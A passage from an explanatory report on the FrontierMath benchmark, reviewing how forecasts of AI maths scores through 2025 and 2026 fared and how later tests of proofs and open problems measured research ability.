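Epoch AI could run a sharper test by counting how often GPT-5 had given the exact wrong answer in an old key. It still had old answers in January 2026, when it regraded earlier runs. A model might occasionally make the same mistake as a problem's author. But the answers are long and hard to guess, so more than a few matches would be difficult to explain without memorisation, especially if they were rare on the held-out problems.

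## What the score let people forecast about AI and mathematics

The June 2026 correction of FrontierMath makes the record of forecasts harder to interpret, because most forecasters predicted scores on v1, while the newest results come from v2.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking people to forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The median answer was 40%. The best score on v1 at the end of that year was 40.7%, or 118 of 290 problems, according to Epoch AI's review of the survey. The median was this close because two groups had erred in opposite directions and their errors largely offset each other.

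The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. People who answered before the announcement knew of no score above 2%. Their median forecast was roughly 10%, about 30 points too low, and o3's reported score beat it before 2025 began. People who answered afterwards had a median forecast of roughly 50%, about 10 points too high. The median for the two groups combined was within a point of the outcome.

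The second group probably overshot in part because it started from OpenAI's own figure for o3, while the organisers judged the forecasts by Epoch AI's tests, which gave lower scores.

Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Of the 132 valid ranges for FrontierMath, 76.5% did, so these people judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They weren't typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

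The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). In an early-2025 snapshot, 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%. The last displayed estimate was 42.4%, from 22 forecasters. The drop probably reflects the modest scores in Epoch AI's own tests that year. Forecasters who update near the deadline already know most of the answer, so the last estimate deserves much less credit than a similar one made in January.

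### An accurate forecast of a faulty test

The forecasters who said 40% were right about the score Epoch AI would publish. But if the published 40.7% is adjusted to count only sound problems, as GPT-5's score was when it rose from 25% to 44%, it becomes about 71%, or somewhat less if models got credit for a few faulty problems. Anyone who expected the best model to solve about 40% of hard problems with correct answer keys was therefore far too pessimistic.

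The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had made the opposite kind of error. In May 2025 this researcher expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later wrote that even 75% would not have been an unreasonable forecast. The argument was that about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and models would soon be able to do most of those. (In the problems Epoch AI actually used, the share was about 60%.)

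The researcher counted the forecast as a miss and blamed it on giving o3's sudden jump too much weight and on trusting the tiers. The tiers don't separate what AI can solve from what it can't, partly because models can guess some answers from an informal argument. Both explanations are reasonable, but the faulty problems may have mattered more. On sound problems, 75% was probably closer to the truth than the survey's celebrated 40%.

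### Forecasts for 2026

In a report on what AI might look like in 2030, Epoch AI projected that the best FrontierMath score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. In October 2025 it called this believable, because models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once. A new model that reliably solved only those problems would be most of the way to 70%.

Epoch AI's projection failed on v1, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52%. A score of 70% would have required 203 correct answers, but only about 166 problems seem to have been sound, so a model would have had to get credit for answers to dozens of faulty ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on v2 in mid-2026. Models therefore reached the projected level of ability roughly on time, despite the lower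 v1 scores.

| Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | v1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Best model, December 2025 | v1 | 41% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | v1 | 52% | – |
| GPT-5 | v2 | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | v2 | – | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | v2 | – | 98% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch AI now lists 100% as the best score on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 did as well on Tier 4 as on the supposedly easier problems, so the tiers no longer reflect difficulty for the strongest models.

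Epoch AI had suggested counting the newly solved problems that no earlier model had ever solved, to tell whether higher scores reflected better reliability or new ability. On Tiers 1–3 of v1, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% is 145 problems, fewer than the 165 that models had already solved at least once by October 2025, so better reliability could explain the whole rise from GPT-5's score. On Tier 4, models clearly showed new ability. GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems that no earlier model had solved, as The Decoder reported, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved one more.

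In August 2025, eight months after OpenAI announced o3, the writer Benjamin Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026) acknowledges in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his forecast was much too slow. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 40% is a v1 score and the 94% is almost certainly a v2 score, but the forecast was too low on either version, because models passed 32% on v1 a year early.

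Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although at the low end of a benchmark a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. GPT-5 scored 25% in the month he made his forecast, so he predicted a rise of only seven points over the next sixteen months.

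Forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress in 2026. In May, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* thought a score of 60–70% was most likely and gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. The market's rules allow an updated version of Tier 4 if it is about as difficult, so the v2 results should count. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, perhaps because the problems had changed while the question was open.

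### The trouble with a straight line

A forecaster could draw a straight line from the 2% of November 2024 to a later score of 25% and extend it to 100%. With OpenAI's figure for o3, from December 2024, the line reaches 100% in early May 2025. With Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, from August 2025, it reaches 100% in about January 2028, more than two and a half years later.

Neither line follows a single quantity, since part of each rise comes from changes to the scaffold and the problem set.

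Scores rose 69 points from GPT-5's original 25% to the 94% reached in September 2026, but GPT-5 itself now scores 55% with corrected problems and changed settings. About 30 of the 69 points came from those changes, and about 39 from better models. Even if the test stays the same, a straight-line forecast is unreliable near the top because a model can't score more than 100%. Todd's rule about doublings has the same limit, since a score of 55% can't double.

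### Short answers and proofs

These scores may not be a good measure of research ability, because FrontierMath asks for answers that somebody already knows, and a model with wide knowledge and a computer can sometimes find them without the reasoning the problem's author had in mind. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Using the preprint was fair, and a good mathematician would have done the same, but the problem then tested literature search more than invention. Every question on the test is also known to have a definite answer, which is usually not true of research questions.

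Experience in late 2025 seemed to support this argument. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in a January 2026 interview for Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* that he asked models for ideas whenever he thought about an open problem, and that the ideas were "almost always sort of nonsense". The best model had just scored 41% on FrontierMath. Todd had also expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like those with a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award offered for each of seven famous problems.

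Other tests soon addressed the complaint about proofs directly. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, asks AI systems to write full proofs for ten research problems whose solutions are known but unpublished, and experts grade them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven right in June 2026. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36, and ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses the same model, got nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). The reviewers still found the writing weak, and only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. But Astra, which was near the top of FrontierMath, could also prove most of the First Proof problems.

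### Problems nobody had solved

In January 2026, Epoch AI started another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which contains only questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there is no answer key for a model to memorise. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem asks for something that is hard to find but that a program can check. An editorial board that includes Litt rates each problem's importance from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

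One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians had built many smaller ones, but 668 was the smallest size for which they didn't know whether one exists. There are far too many possible grids to try them all, but a program can check a proposed grid almost instantly, because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

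GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems when it came out in March 2026. The first AI solution that Epoch AI announced settled a conjecture the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019, as its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes. The problem was in the lowest category of importance, and Epoch AI later dropped it as not notable enough. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, crediting three people and the company's model Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counts this problem as solved by AI. By autumn 2026, ten of the 49 problems had solutions, five of them by AI alone.

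Credit is often hard to assign. In August, mathematicians working with AI solved another problem on the list, finding a polynomial whose roots have the symmetry group M23. One of them said it would probably be impossible to cleanly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Epoch AI first recorded this as a human solution, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

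Some objections to short-answer tests also apply to Open Problems. It favours questions that ask for a concrete object, and Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially good at those. But Epoch AI also guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, so a score of ten out of 49 is better than it looks.

### Which readings of GPT-5's score held up

Sceptics were right that GPT-5's 25% was no evidence that it could do original research. GPT-5.4 Pro scored twice as high on the same version and still solved no open problem when Epoch AI tested it. But those who expected AI to remain unable to solve open problems were wrong within months. Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on v2, helped find an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, an old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample was announced on 19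 July 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

Optimists who saw the score as one point in a steep upward trend made better forecasts than almost anyone else. But even a near-perfect FrontierMath score would have been a poor estimate of a model's success rate on research problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 important problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models had to write each proof in Lean, the proof-checking software, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while Claude Fable 5 and three other models solved none.

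That test is harder than ordinary research because it requires proofs in Lean. One AI proof about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI published that month.

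OpenAI's release also gives a rough success rate, which announcements of single breakthroughs don't. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs. The overall rate is far below the 98% that GPT-6 Astra scored on Tier 4, but these problems were unsolved, and each result used only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.
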